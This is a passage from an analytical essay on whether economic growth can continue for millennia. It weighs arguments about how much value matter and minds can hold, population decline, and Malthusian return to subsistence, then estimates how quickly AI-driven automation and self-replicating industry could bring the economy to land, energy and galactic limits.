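Karnofsky's smaller factor, which would require about 3×10⁸⁰ people, is less clear-cut. If people turned the galaxy's ordinary matter into carbon and stored one bit per atom, about 30 trillion people would share each bit. But if they turned its entire mass, including dark matter, into circulating light that stored information, Sandberg and Manheim's figures would allow about 5×10²⁴ bits per person, probably far more than a mind needs. No one knows how to build this, and the speed of light would prevent anyone from doing it within 8,200 years. Karnofsky's scenario is therefore impossible because of distance and engineering, rather than any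 limit on how many minds matter can hold.

Growth that continued for much longer than that would have to come from better lives.

### Caplan's virtual worlds

Hanson's post answered Bryan Caplan, who had argued on Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter. Caplan expected working virtual reality within a century, and he saw no reason why growth of 1% or even 10% a year couldn't then continue forever in simulations. Everyone could rule an infinite universe in a simulation, though not in real life. He didn't think computing power would limit this growth, since few people would care whether a virtual world was accurate down to the microscopic level.

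Several of Caplan's readers objected that simulations run on physical computers, so people would eventually have to choose between running more minds and giving existing minds richer worlds. They are right, but Caplan's argument requires only that people value each new world more than the last, even if computing stops growing.

Hanson doubted that people could do this, because he thinks video games and films already provide much of what virtual reality has to offer. Sharper pictures and better stories would add value, but far less than a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰. One of his readers, a keen gamer, agreed that doubling the number of towns or planets in a game soon stops making it more fun.

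### The sixty-nine dice

To show how good a life would have to be, Hanson proposed a gamble. Someone living at subsistence level can either have today's average living standard for certain, which he takes to be 20 times higher, or roll 69 ten-sided dice. If every die shows 1, her living standard becomes 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence. Otherwise she stays at subsistence.

Suppose that her wellbeing is the square root of her income, with subsistence income set at 1. Her wellbeing is then 1 at subsistence, about 4.5 at today's average and 10⁷⁰ at the imagined standard. The chance that all 69 dice show 1 is 10⁻⁶⁹, so the gamble gives her an expected wellbeing of:

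1 + 10⁻⁶⁹ × 10⁷⁰ = 11

This is more than 4.5, so she should take the gamble. Her chance of winning is roughly that of picking one particular atom at random from a fifth of the atoms in the galaxy. Hanson thinks no experience could be good enough to make a human prefer such a gamble to a large and certain improvement, so no human could have a living standard 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence.

The result depends heavily on the square root. The table repeats the calculation for other formulas, where c is income.

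| Wellbeing | Smallest chance of winning she should accept | Most dice she should roll |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of c | 3×10⁻⁷⁰ | 69 |
| Fourth root of c | 10⁻³⁵ | 34 |
| Logarithm of c | 0.9% | 2 |
| c/(1 + c) | 90% | none |

Hanson gives 35 dice for the fourth root, but by this calculation the 35th just tips the balance towards the certain gain.

If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, the imagined living standard no longer implies a ridiculous choice, since giving up a certain twentyfold rise for a 1% chance of such riches is bold but not insane. But the riches are then worth only about 108 times as much as the twentyfold rise. In the last row, wellbeing has a maximum, and most of the possible gain comes from escaping subsistence. Hanson's example is therefore strong evidence against exponential growth in how good a human life is, but much weaker evidence against exponential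 growth in income.

It also assumes that people should weigh tiny chances in proportion to their size. Someone who ignores any chance below one in a trillion would refuse the dice no matter how good the prize was, so we couldn't tell from her refusal how much she valued it.

Caplan wasn't persuaded. In a second Econlib post (2009), he imagined a universe with one person and a machine that makes whatever he thinks of happen. If this person finds virtual reality a good substitute for the real thing, Caplan asked, why not call his standard of living infinitely higher than ours? Hanson added a reply on Overcoming Bias, asking whether the man would give up half his income for an arbitrarily small chance of playing god, or live on half his income for most of his life in return for an arbitrarily short spell in the machine. Hanson clearly thought not. Caplan's example establishes that the man gets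 everything he wants, but not that he wants it infinitely much.

Hanson restricts his claim to "creatures like us", and he accepts that someone might design creatures able to value things much more. His book *The Age of Em*, quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, also limits the claim to "human-like psychologies".

### Karnofsky's perfect year

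In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky accepted that people might find a new experience or drug they valued enormously. If the market valued one experience at 10⁸⁵ dollars, a single person having it would make the economy about 10⁷¹ times as large as today's. The 10²⁸ atoms of one human body would be enough for this, without anyone having to fit world economies into individual atoms.

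Karnofsky points out that at such a price, a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of the experience would be worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. A risk-neutral person who valued her own life at about that much would accept almost certain death for that chance. If one person for every atom in the galaxy took the gamble, there would still be a 90% chance that all of them died. He admits that risk neutrality is a doubtful assumption, because someone might pay an enormous amount for an experience without valuing it anywhere near 10⁷¹ times as much as her life.

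His other illustration doesn't rely on gambles. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the world's output for a whole year. He thinks it can hardly be worth more, because that year included the second and everything else that happened. A "perfect year" consists entirely of such seconds. He then imagines turning every atom in the galaxy into a person having a perfect year, and finds that 2% growth would reach that total value in 9,150 years. He counted 3×10⁸ seconds in a year, ten times too many, but correcting this brings the date forward by only about 115 years. After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those atoms would need a year 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

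Karnofsky calls this unlikely rather than impossible, and says he never meant his argument as a mathematical proof. He thinks anyone who expects 2% growth for 10,000 years needs a positive reason, and that a trend only a couple of centuries old isn't much of a reason. This puts the burden of proof in a reasonable place, but it leaves open whether anything limits how much value an atom can hold.

### More states than atoms

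The number of atoms is a poor measure of what matter can do, because that depends on how people arrange them. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible arrangements, or states. If value could rise in proportion to the number of states, one more bit every 35 years would sustain 2% growth. All 8,200 years of growth in Karnofsky's example would need only 234 bits, which 234 atoms could store.

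Slow settlement of space wouldn't matter either. If the number of bits grew with the cube of time, the number of states would grow faster than any steady exponential. At the galaxy's limit of about 10¹⁰⁶ bits, the number of states has about 3×10¹⁰⁵ digits, whereas the growth factor for 100,000 years at 2% has 861. Sandberg and Manheim's main text uses a higher limit of 10¹³⁴ bits, which they got by multiplying the limit for one cubic centimetre by the galaxy's volume. The limit actually grows with surface area, but the argument holds with either figure.

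Toby Ord raised the problem in a comment on Hanson's post in 2009. If a region has finitely many possible states and each has a finite value, there must be a highest value, but this doesn't establish how high it is or how quickly it rises as the region grows. Ord added that it is only a conjecture that the number of states is finite, though most experts think it is probably true, and that some arrangement of matter might have infinite value.

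The number of atoms doesn't limit value by itself, as the critics say, but a huge number of states, like a huge number of recipes, needn't include any very valuable ones. A light switch has two states, and one could be slightly better than the other or 10¹⁰⁰ times better. A computer with ten gigabytes of memory has vastly more possible states than one with a single gigabyte, but it is useful for running about ten times as many programs. Most of the possible states of either computer are noise, and a reader of Overcoming Bias made the same objection about arrangements of atoms. Sandberg and Manheim doubt that value could consist merely of storing large numbers, as it would for an AI that cared only about the number in its own memory.

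### How much can a mind value?

Sandberg and Manheim argue that value is limited by the minds that judge it. In their view, value matters to a decision only if some physical being can represent it and compare it with the alternatives. A finite brain, or a finite galaxy full of brains, can distinguish only finitely many levels of value.

Sandberg and Manheim extend this to people who consider some things infinitely better than others. Suppose someone would prefer one more human life to any number of bananas, and one more banana to any number of blueberries. If the universe has room for at most nine of each, she can score a blueberry as 1, a banana as 10 and a life as 100. The digits of the total then count lives, bananas and blueberries, in that order, so a higher total always means an outcome she prefers. In a larger universe the scores are larger but still finite. Their own formula scores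 the top item slightly too low, at 82 in this example, so nine bananas would outweigh a life, but this is easy to fix.

A person who would accept any chance of some prize, however small, must value it without limit, so tiny probabilities need a separate argument. Sandberg and Manheim imagine Robert, who prefers a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of $100 billion to a certain dollar. If he thought the money that unlikely, no bank statement or newspaper report could convince him he had won, because a mistake or a delusion would always be a more likely explanation. They conclude that decisions should ignore probabilities too small for any possible evidence to overcome. This is plausible but more contestable than the rest, because a prize may be worth having even if the winner never believes they have won.

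If all of this is right, value is finite, but 2% growth wouldn't reach the limit for more than 10¹⁰⁰ years. Sandberg and Manheim accept that possible value may far exceed anything people now imagine. Their firmer claim about growth is in the table of returns, and it relies on guesses about how much each person could produce.

The risks people would accept suggest a far lower limit, and some readers of Karnofsky's essay have argued along these lines. Suppose a typical person would refuse to let everyone alive die for a chance at the best possible world if that chance were less than one in a million. Then she values that world at most a million times as much as everyone's survival. Value growing at 2% a year would rise a millionfold in about 700 years. One in a million is only a guess, but even one in a trillion trillion would allow only about 2,800 years of such growth.

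The strongest reply to Hanson and Karnofsky is that this reasoning applies to present humans, and future minds may be different. The limit then depends on how value increases with the size of a mind. A commenter on Overcoming Bias wondered whether many simple minds or a few very complex ones would produce more wellbeing from the same matter. If a mind that uses a million times as much computing has at most a million times as much wellbeing, value can't outgrow computing, and growth must eventually slow to the pace at which a civilisation gains resources. If large minds have disproportionately more wellbeing, value could grow faster than resources for a long time. There is no evidence either way, because nobody can yet measure even two people's wellbeing on a common scale.

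Even if each atom can be made to hold much more value, steady growth of 2% a year for thousands of years would be strange. Karnofsky expects that people would have to discover what makes experiences valuable, and how to arrange matter to produce them, before they could create so much value. A civilisation that knew this would probably rearrange its matter quickly and come close to the limit, wherever it lies, rather than improve by 2% a year for another 10,000 years.

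## Will growth level off, fall back or speed up before it reaches a limit?

Physical limits imply that growth must end, but not when or how large the economy will be by then. Karnofsky describes three possibilities. In stagnation, growth fades and the economy settles at some maximum size. In an explosion, growth speeds up until it hits the limits. In a collapse, a global catastrophe kills everyone or sets civilisation back so far that it never grows at today's rate again.

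Karnofsky doubts that a gradual slowdown is the most likely future, because growth has sped up over most of history. The historical record doesn't point to collapse either, but he takes the possibility seriously because of nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and advanced AI.

### Levelling off at the ceiling

The simplest model of stagnation is the logistic curve, which biologists use for populations that fill up a habitat:

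growth rate = r(1 − Y/K)

Here Y is output, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate when the ceiling is far away. Suppose r is 2% and the ceiling is 7,000 times today's output, roughly the highest that Hein and Rudelle calculated for the Earth. After 330 years output would be a tenth of the ceiling and would still be growing by 1.8% a year. Growth would then fall to 0.2% a year in only 220 years, and this slowdown would take the same time however high the ceiling was.

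At least on this model, a limit barely slows growth until output gets close to it, so if growth is slowing today, a limit thousands of times higher than present output can't be the reason.

### Running short of ideas and people

Growth might stop far below the physical limit if people stopped finding new ideas. In most economic models, a larger population finds more ideas and so becomes richer. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) asks what happens if the population shrinks instead. He cites 2019 United Nations fertility figures of 1.8 children per woman in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. A stable population needs slightly more than two.

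In his simplest model, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to the number of people. If the population falls by 1% a year, so does that growth rate, from 1% now to 0.37% after a century. These shrinking gains add up to a finite total:

final income per person = present income × exp(g/η)

Here g is the present growth rate of income per person and η is the rate at which the population falls. If both are 1% a year, income per person levels off at 2.7 times its present level.

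In a second model, ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Jones takes the size of this effect from case studies he did with Nicholas Bloom and others. Their estimates imply that once productivity has doubled, it takes six to eight times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same percentage rate.

The table applies Jones's formulas to an economy where income per person now grows by 1% a year. He gives income levels for a population falling by 1% a year, but his timings match a fall of 0.5%, so the table shows both rates.

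| | Population falls 0.5% a year | Population falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Final income, ideas no harder to find | 7.4 times today's | 2.7 times today's |
| Years until half the gain has come | 250 | 97 |
| Final income, ideas harder to find | 1.9–2.5 times today's | 1.6–1.9 times today's |
| Years until half the gain has come | 85–133 | 49–73 |

Total output does much worse, because fewer and fewer people earn these incomes. If the population fell by 1% a year, it would drop from 8 billion to about 54 million after 500 years, and even in the more optimistic model those people would produce less than 2% of what the world produces now. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, and it requires a falling population. If the population stayed constant, even at a small size, income would rise without limit but more and more slowly. With ideas getting harder to find, it would be only three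 to five times today's level after a thousand years.

Jones also finds that, in a version of the model where families choose how many children to have, the best possible policy leads to lasting growth if society adopts it soon enough. After a long enough decline, even that policy ends in an empty planet.

In slides discussing the paper at the Hoover Institution, the economist Sam Kortum (2022, *The End of Economic Growth?*) says he feels wistful imagining the last million people on Earth, but isn't sure he cares if they are only 2.7 times richer than us. If the population shrank by 1% a year, it would take about 900 years to fall to a million. The weakest part of Jones's argument is the assumption that fertility would stay low for that long. Jones mentions that evolution might favour groups with high fertility, such as Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, who have had more than seven children per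 woman in recent decades. AI systems might also do the research that the missing people would have done.

### Has growth already peaked?

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher, thinks the world economy's growth rate may already have peaked. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he points out that world output grew by about 6% in 1965 and doubled three times over the next 47 years, but grew by only about 3.5% in 2012. In earlier periods, growth had always been faster after three doublings, apart from rare fluctuations.

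Vinding also considered a scenario in which growth slows after 1965 in the same way that it had sped up before. Growth would then fall to 1.8% in 2037, 1% in 2082 and 0.25% in 2372. The economy would add about $3 trillion a year (in 1990 prices), and by 2992 it would be 32 times as large as in 2012. If it kept adding the same amount each year, it would need more than 150,000 years to reach the ceiling in the logistic example. The growth rate would be close to zero for almost all of that time, even though no physical limit had slowed it.

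He admits that the past doesn't fit this pattern well, because the three doublings before 1965 took 65 years and the next three took 47. In his 2022 revision, he leaves out the projection and tentatively concludes that growth is unlikely to stay well above today's rates.

In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding adds that scientific progress has slowed, that Moore's law is ending and that many machines are already close to their maximum efficiency. Some of his evidence is out of date. He wrote that the computing power used for the largest AI training runs had apparently stopped growing after 2018, but investment in data centres has boomed since.

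The 1960s peak was also partly due to temporary boosts. World population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, and countries such as Japan were catching up with the frontier at a pace they couldn't sustain. The frontier can keep advancing by 2% a year without either boost. Vinding's evidence is a good reason to doubt that the world will reach 6% growth again the way it did in the 1960s, but only a weak reason to expect growth to approach zero within a few centuries.

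### Growth that speeds up

A much longer view of history gives the opposite forecast. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. They start at $1.6 billion a year, which is 4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each. He fitted a model in which growth depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Yᴮ

Here s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next three take about 14, 9 and 6. In this pattern, called hyperbolic growth, infinitely many doublings fit into about 63 years.

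Roodman added random shocks to the model, to represent events like the Black Death, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations. Starting from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, give or take 16 years, and a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that output never becomes infinite. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), a new version of the work, still gives 2047.

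The model also has a basis in economic theory. Suppose an economy with one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology produces one unit of output, and over a generation people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. If people keep investing the same shares of output, it reaches 36 in the next generation and 1,764 in the one after. Standard models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much people spend on research.

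Output can't become infinite, so the model must leave out something that matters when output is very large. New inventions take time to spread, for example, and production uses up natural resources. When Roodman added resources that sunlight slowly renews and production depletes, output exploded and then crashed as the resources ran out. He doesn't treat that as a forecast, because people in the model can't change their behaviour when resources become scarce. He concludes that growth is unstable and that the economy might shoot up, plunge or do both.

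A similar forecast has failed before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade. Tom Davidson gives a reason in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. Economic growth could keep speeding up while higher output led to more people, who had more ideas. This feedback broke down once richer people started having fewer children, and frontier growth has been roughly steady since about 1880. Something else, such as AI, would have to restore the feedback for growth to speed up again.

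Recent growth is well below what Roodman's fit requires. If we ignore the random shocks, the time left until infinite output is 1/(B × growth rate). For 28 years to have been left in 2019, output should have been growing by about 6.5% a year, but it had grown by an average of only 3.7% since 2000. Roodman acknowledges that growth has been slower and steadier since 1990 than his model predicts, and that it was faster than predicted in the 19th century. Vinding considers these errors strong evidence that the model doesn't describe our actual path.

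### One long acceleration or a few jumps?

Critics also doubt that there was a smooth acceleration to extrapolate. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) reviewed the evidence on growth before the Industrial Revolution, including archaeological data that economists had not used, and found that a one-off jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. Much of the early data is also extremely unreliable. For example, the economist Michael Kremer's influential population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

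In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted that the early data was poor but defended gradual acceleration. He argued that a model with three separate growth periods should fit better than a hyperbolic curve because it has more parameters, yet it fits the comparatively reliable data since 1500 terribly. Roodman also replied there, saying that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to output (B = 1), although any B above zero leads to infinite output. But he accepted that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, and that these may all be in the past.

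Even if growth did come in separate periods, it might still speed up again. Hanson noted that the farming and industrial economies each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before, and suggested that a new kind of economy could appear within a century and double about every two weeks. Karnofsky argues in *A note on historical economic growth* that his conclusions would therefore still stand, though with somewhat weaker support. But Hanson based his forecast on only two past transitions, and he says the pattern only "weakly suggests" a third.

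Explosive growth would reach the limits quickly. Karnofsky calculates that an economy doubling every year would outgrow the number of atoms in the galaxy within about 250 years, and one doubling every month within about 20 years. If energy use rose in proportion to output, it would match the Sun's total power much sooner, after 44 doublings.

### Back to subsistence

Income per person could fall even if total output never does. Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias that economic growth must eventually fall below feasible population growth, and he predicts that income per person will fall when that happens. He expects that as long as people can choose how many children to have, some will have a heritable inclination to double their numbers at least every century. Once output doubles more slowly than that, he expects their descendants to eventually push average income down to subsistence, which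 *The Logic of the Malthusian* defines as the income at which births equal deaths.

A population doubles every century if it grows by only 0.7% a year. DeLong, in *Tuesday Economic Growth Blogging*, estimates that a well-fed pre-industrial population grows by 1.4% a year or more. Yet the human population grew by only about 0.08% a year between 3000 BC and 1500, presumably because most people weren't well fed. Space settlement wouldn't prevent a return to those conditions, because the resources it provides would grow with the cube of time, and so by less than 0.7% a year after about 430 years.

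The fall could still take many centuries. If a group with this inclination started as 1% of an otherwise stable population and doubled every century, it would need about 660 years to equal everyone else in number. If the whole population then doubled every century while output stayed constant, incomes would take another 430 years to fall from 20 times subsistence, Hanson's figure for today's average, to subsistence.

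Thomas Malthus made a similar argument in 1798, and it failed to predict the next two centuries. A historian's blog post, *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), argues that Malthus's conclusion follows from his premises but that the premises are faulty. Hanson has better support for his premise about resources, because the speed of light limits how fast they can grow, whereas Malthus could only guess about food. Hanson's premise about population is more doubtful. Fertility has been falling almost everywhere, and a group can stay large only if its children keep its customs, which many may not do over 600 years.

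Hanson and Jones draw opposite conclusions from the same low birth rates. Jones assumes that average fertility stays low, while Hanson expects exceptional groups with high fertility to grow until they set the average. In a later post, *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson predicts that our civilisation will probably fall and that descendants of groups like the Amish will build the ones that replace it.

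People might also limit their numbers deliberately. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a world government could do this, or that countries with very strong defences could limit their own populations and keep everyone else out. Hanson replied that the second option might keep most people in those countries rich, but not the typical person in the world. A commenter compared population limits to the way the human body controls its cells, where signals stop healthy cells from dividing and the immune system kills most of those that don't stop. Any such limits would have to work indefinitely, since a group that escaped them could start growing again.

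In *Good News About Subsistence*, Bryan Caplan accepts Hanson's conclusion for flesh-and-blood people but thinks it sounds worse than it is. Families who have fewer children and leave them more money can stay rich, although other people's descendants will increasingly outnumber theirs. Subsistence would mean only that the average person couldn't afford to raise more than two children. Entertainment, art and virtual reality could be very cheap, so anyone who gave up having a child could enjoy plenty of them. Caplan adds that Hanson wouldn't call his own forecast gloomy, because Hanson cares about total rather than average welfare, and a huge population of poor people could have more total welfare than a small population of rich ones.

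## How quickly could advanced AI bring the economy to its physical limits?

At 2% growth a year, the economy would take centuries to reach even the nearest physical limits. Some economists and AI researchers think AI could raise growth to 30% a year or more, the usual threshold for explosive growth. At 30%, output would double about every 2.6 years instead of every 35, so the economy would reach any given limit in about one-thirteenth of the time.

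### Workers that investment can buy

A company that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets much less than twice the output, because each worker can use only so many machines. The same is true of a whole economy, and investment can't quickly produce more people. If AI systems and robots could do every job, investors could double the workforce just as they double the machines. The added workers would produce more output, which would be invested in still more workers, and some of them would do research that made all the others more productive. AI would then restore the feedback that, according to Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, ended in the late 19th century, when higher output stopped leading to more people.

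Erdil and Besiroglu describe such an economy with a simple production function:

Y = A × Kᵝ

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, and K is the stock of capital, which now includes the machines that do people's jobs. If β is 1, doubling the capital doubles output, as would happen if investors built an exact copy of every factory. If β is below 1, doubling the capital less than doubles output, because production also depends on something that investors can't copy, such as land.

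Technology also improves with spending on research, although new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, doubling research spending multiplies A by 2 to the power r. Erdil and Besiroglu put r at about 0.32, based on US data. If people invest a constant share of output, growth accelerates when:

β + r > 1

If β is 1, doubling both capital and research spending multiplies output by about 2.5, so each round of investment funds a proportionally larger one. Growth would still accelerate for any β above 0.68.

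Growth could be explosive even if technology stood still. In another of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, output grows by more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people invest. They estimate that a worker would cost $15,000, so people would have to invest about 20% of output, which is ordinary for a Western country. That estimate assumes the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it performs 10¹⁶, each worker would cost $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produced. At the rate Erdil and Besiroglu cite, chip prices would take about eight years to fall tenfold and bring the cost back to $15,000. Their calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies and assumes that hardware wears out slowly.

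### Factories that build factories

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, asks how quickly an automated economy could physically copy itself. Instead of using such broad formulas, Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used US government tables that record what about 400 industries buy from one another. Steelmakers, for example, buy ore and electricity, and machine builders buy steel. Binder then applied the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such a system can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The calculation assumes American production methods from 2017, with robots and computers in place of workers and no other new technology.

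His blog series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the complications one at a time. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in years.

| What the calculation includes | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night, with normal downtime | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier minerals and fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
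| Time to build and install | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Having to build robots would hardly slow growth, because they would quickly earn back their cost. A $30,000 robot that works nonstop in place of people paid $30 an hour does about $260,000 of work a year, so it covers its cost in six weeks. Today's economy grows slowly because people consume about four fifths of output and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment, and building more factories would be pointless without more workers to staff them.

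These speeds are for an economy that already consists mostly of construction, machinery and metals. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output now, but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing economy. Binder estimates that total output would take several years to double after AI became capable of all human work. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

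When *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets producers change their methods to suit robots, the doubling time shortens to between four and eight months, before any allowance for consumption. Another part of the paper finds that energy would hold growth back most, because power plants take longer than any other kind of capital to produce enough to replace themselves, and the economy can't keep growing faster than its slowest essential sector.

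### How many doublings remain?

The table shows how soon fast growth would reach physical limits if land and energy use rose in proportion to output. The land limit assumes, following Erdil and Besiroglu, that built-up land covers 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land.

| Limit | Doublings from today | Growth of 2% a year | Growth of 30% a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
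|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People build on all habitable land | 6 | 210 years | 16 years | 6 years | 6 months |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 6 K | 9 | 310 years | 23 years | 9 years | 9 months |
| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | 13 | 460 years | 35 years | 13 years | 13 months |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 44 | 1,550 years | 120 years | 44 years | 4 years |
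| One of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy | 232 | 8,100 years | 610 years | 232 years | 19 years |

The last row comes from Karnofsky's comparison with the galaxy's atoms, but growth would end long before that point. A settled sphere that doubled in volume every year would have to expand at the speed of light once its radius reached 3.8 light-years, and the nearest star after the Sun is 4.2 light-years away. An economy that doubled every year would therefore have to slow down before leaving the solar system, unless it kept getting more output from each joule.

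Greater efficiency would let the economy grow for longer on Earth, but not much longer. If output kept rising with energy use in the way Hein and Rudelle found, it could double about 20 times, rather than 13, before energy use matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. An economy that mostly builds machines might use energy less efficiently than today's economy does.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resources must eventually limit growth, but ask whether those limits would come soon enough to prevent explosive growth. They calculate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land nearly a hundredfold, so output could grow about a hundredfold even without efficiency gains. At 30% growth a year, a hundredfold increase would take about 18 years. They conclude that land and energy wouldn't prevent explosive growth if the shift to full automation took 20 years or less.

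They also make a rough estimate from history. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the farming era, and only one new obstacle, slow population growth, has appeared in that time. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold again. They think the chance is well below that, because land, energy and capital all seem to leave plenty of room for faster growth.

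*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that efficiency gains lead people to use more energy in total, so tightening thermodynamic limits rule out explosive growth. But ten years of 30% annual growth would multiply output by only about 14. If energy use rose in proportion, its waste heat would be about half a watt per square metre, less than a fifth of the present warming effect of the greenhouse gases people have added. Thermodynamics alone would therefore allow a decade of explosive growth, though burning fossil fuels to power it would be disastrous for the climate.

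In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) expects the limits on growth to loosen just after AI surpasses human intelligence, because better technology could replace scarce materials given enough energy. But he warns that a sharp acceleration of growth could soon bring the economy back to its limits.

### How much better could AI itself get?

AI progress also has physical limits, but they are much further away than the limits on industry. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) measures them in effective compute, which counts more efficient software as extra hardware. If software became ten times as efficient, the same chips would provide ten times as much effective compute.

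| Source of improvement | Possible gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹² times | 40 |
| Chip technology | 10⁶ times | 20 |
| Number of chips, powered by energy captured on Earth | 10⁵ times | 17 |
| Number of chips, powered by the Sun's whole output | 10¹⁴ times | 47 |

The first three gains together multiply effective compute by about 10²³. With all the Sun's energy, the figure is 10³².

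The software estimate starts from how efficiently people learn. Forethought assumes that a human learns from about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime and that a future AI model would need 10²⁹ operations to train. Matching human learning would then make training 100,000 times as efficient, if each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's. Better teaching material and better algorithms than the brain's might multiply that gain by another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, for a total of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵. Forethought takes the middle of that range.

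The chip estimate assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers has to erase only about ten bits. If it had to erase a thousand, the possible gain would be about 30,000-fold rather than 3 million-fold. Forethought calls the whole calculation a rough note and is less confident in it than in its other work.

But such errors would change the timing little if progress were fast. If effective compute doubled every six months, the software gains would last 20 years, and a million-fold error in the estimate would change that by 10 years. Software can also improve without new mines or power plants, so AI could become far more capable before industry had grown much. Machines could then be able to do every job sooner.

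### Tasks that only people can do

Economists' most common objection to explosive growth is that some work will be hard to automate. Matt Clancy, an economist, debated this with Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection?* (2023). He described a model in which inventors must complete every one of many tasks to make progress. Each task takes 1% more hours every year because inventing gets harder, but machines also take over 1% of the tasks each year, which frees people to help with the others. The two effects cancel out, and the economy keeps growing at a steady 2%.

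Clancy pointed to the 20th century, when machines replaced dockworkers, assembly workers and human calculators, yet American growth stayed at about 2% a year. Tamay Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required costly changes to everything around them, whereas a general AI could take over many tasks at once. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, sustained for at least a decade. If AI could do most or all human work, Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10–20%, and Besiroglu put it at 65%.

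Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for how much output could rise if machines did some tasks almost for free and people moved to the rest. The table shows its results for different elasticities of substitution between tasks.

| Share of tasks left to people | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | If 0.33 | If 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 times today's | 8 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 100 times | 32 times | 10 times |
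| 5% | 400 times | 89 times | 20 times |

They consider 0.45 to 0.87 plausible, by analogy with estimates of how easily machines replace labour. Even an eightfold rise would count as explosive if it happened within eight years. But every figure in the table is well below the 10,000-fold growth that would match the sunlight reaching the Earth, so partial automation could cause explosive growth that ends far below the physical ceiling.

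Binder replies to this objection using the zero-elasticity case. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and he expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. A 20-fold increase is only about four of the 13 doublings, so the rest depend on whether he is right about that automation.

Automation might also be complete but slow. A 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years would require growth of only about 12% a year, which isn't explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the shift could take longer than 30 or 40 years, because the largest plausible gap in computing power between useful AI and full automation would close sooner than that. Automating the last tasks would also cause the biggest jump in output, since those tasks would have been holding back everything else. Even slow automation would bring the economy close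 to the Earth's limits within a lifetime.

### Construction, chips and raw materials

Physical work takes time even if labour is free. Capital in a half-built factory produces nothing, so if the economy doubles every year, the owner of a factory that takes two years to build forgoes large returns. In Binder's model, two-year delays on buildings raise the doubling time from about 0.9 to 1.4 years, which slows growth without preventing it. Construction can also be faster than that, as when Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

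Production of advanced chips may be harder to expand quickly. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that chipmakers might be unable to double production every year, because their supply chains are complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that chipmakers could make up for long delays by expanding more. But he conceded that he hadn't studied chips in detail and that his broad industry categories could hide a bottleneck.

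Raw materials would probably slow growth less. Mining accounts for about 1% of output, so even if copper and nickel needed two or three times as much equipment to extract, growth would slow only slightly. Oil is the exception, since building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. If solar panels with four hours of battery storage replaced fossil fuels, the economy would double in about 1.5 years, compared with about 1.4 years using nuclear power. Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is too little, so the solar figure is optimistic.

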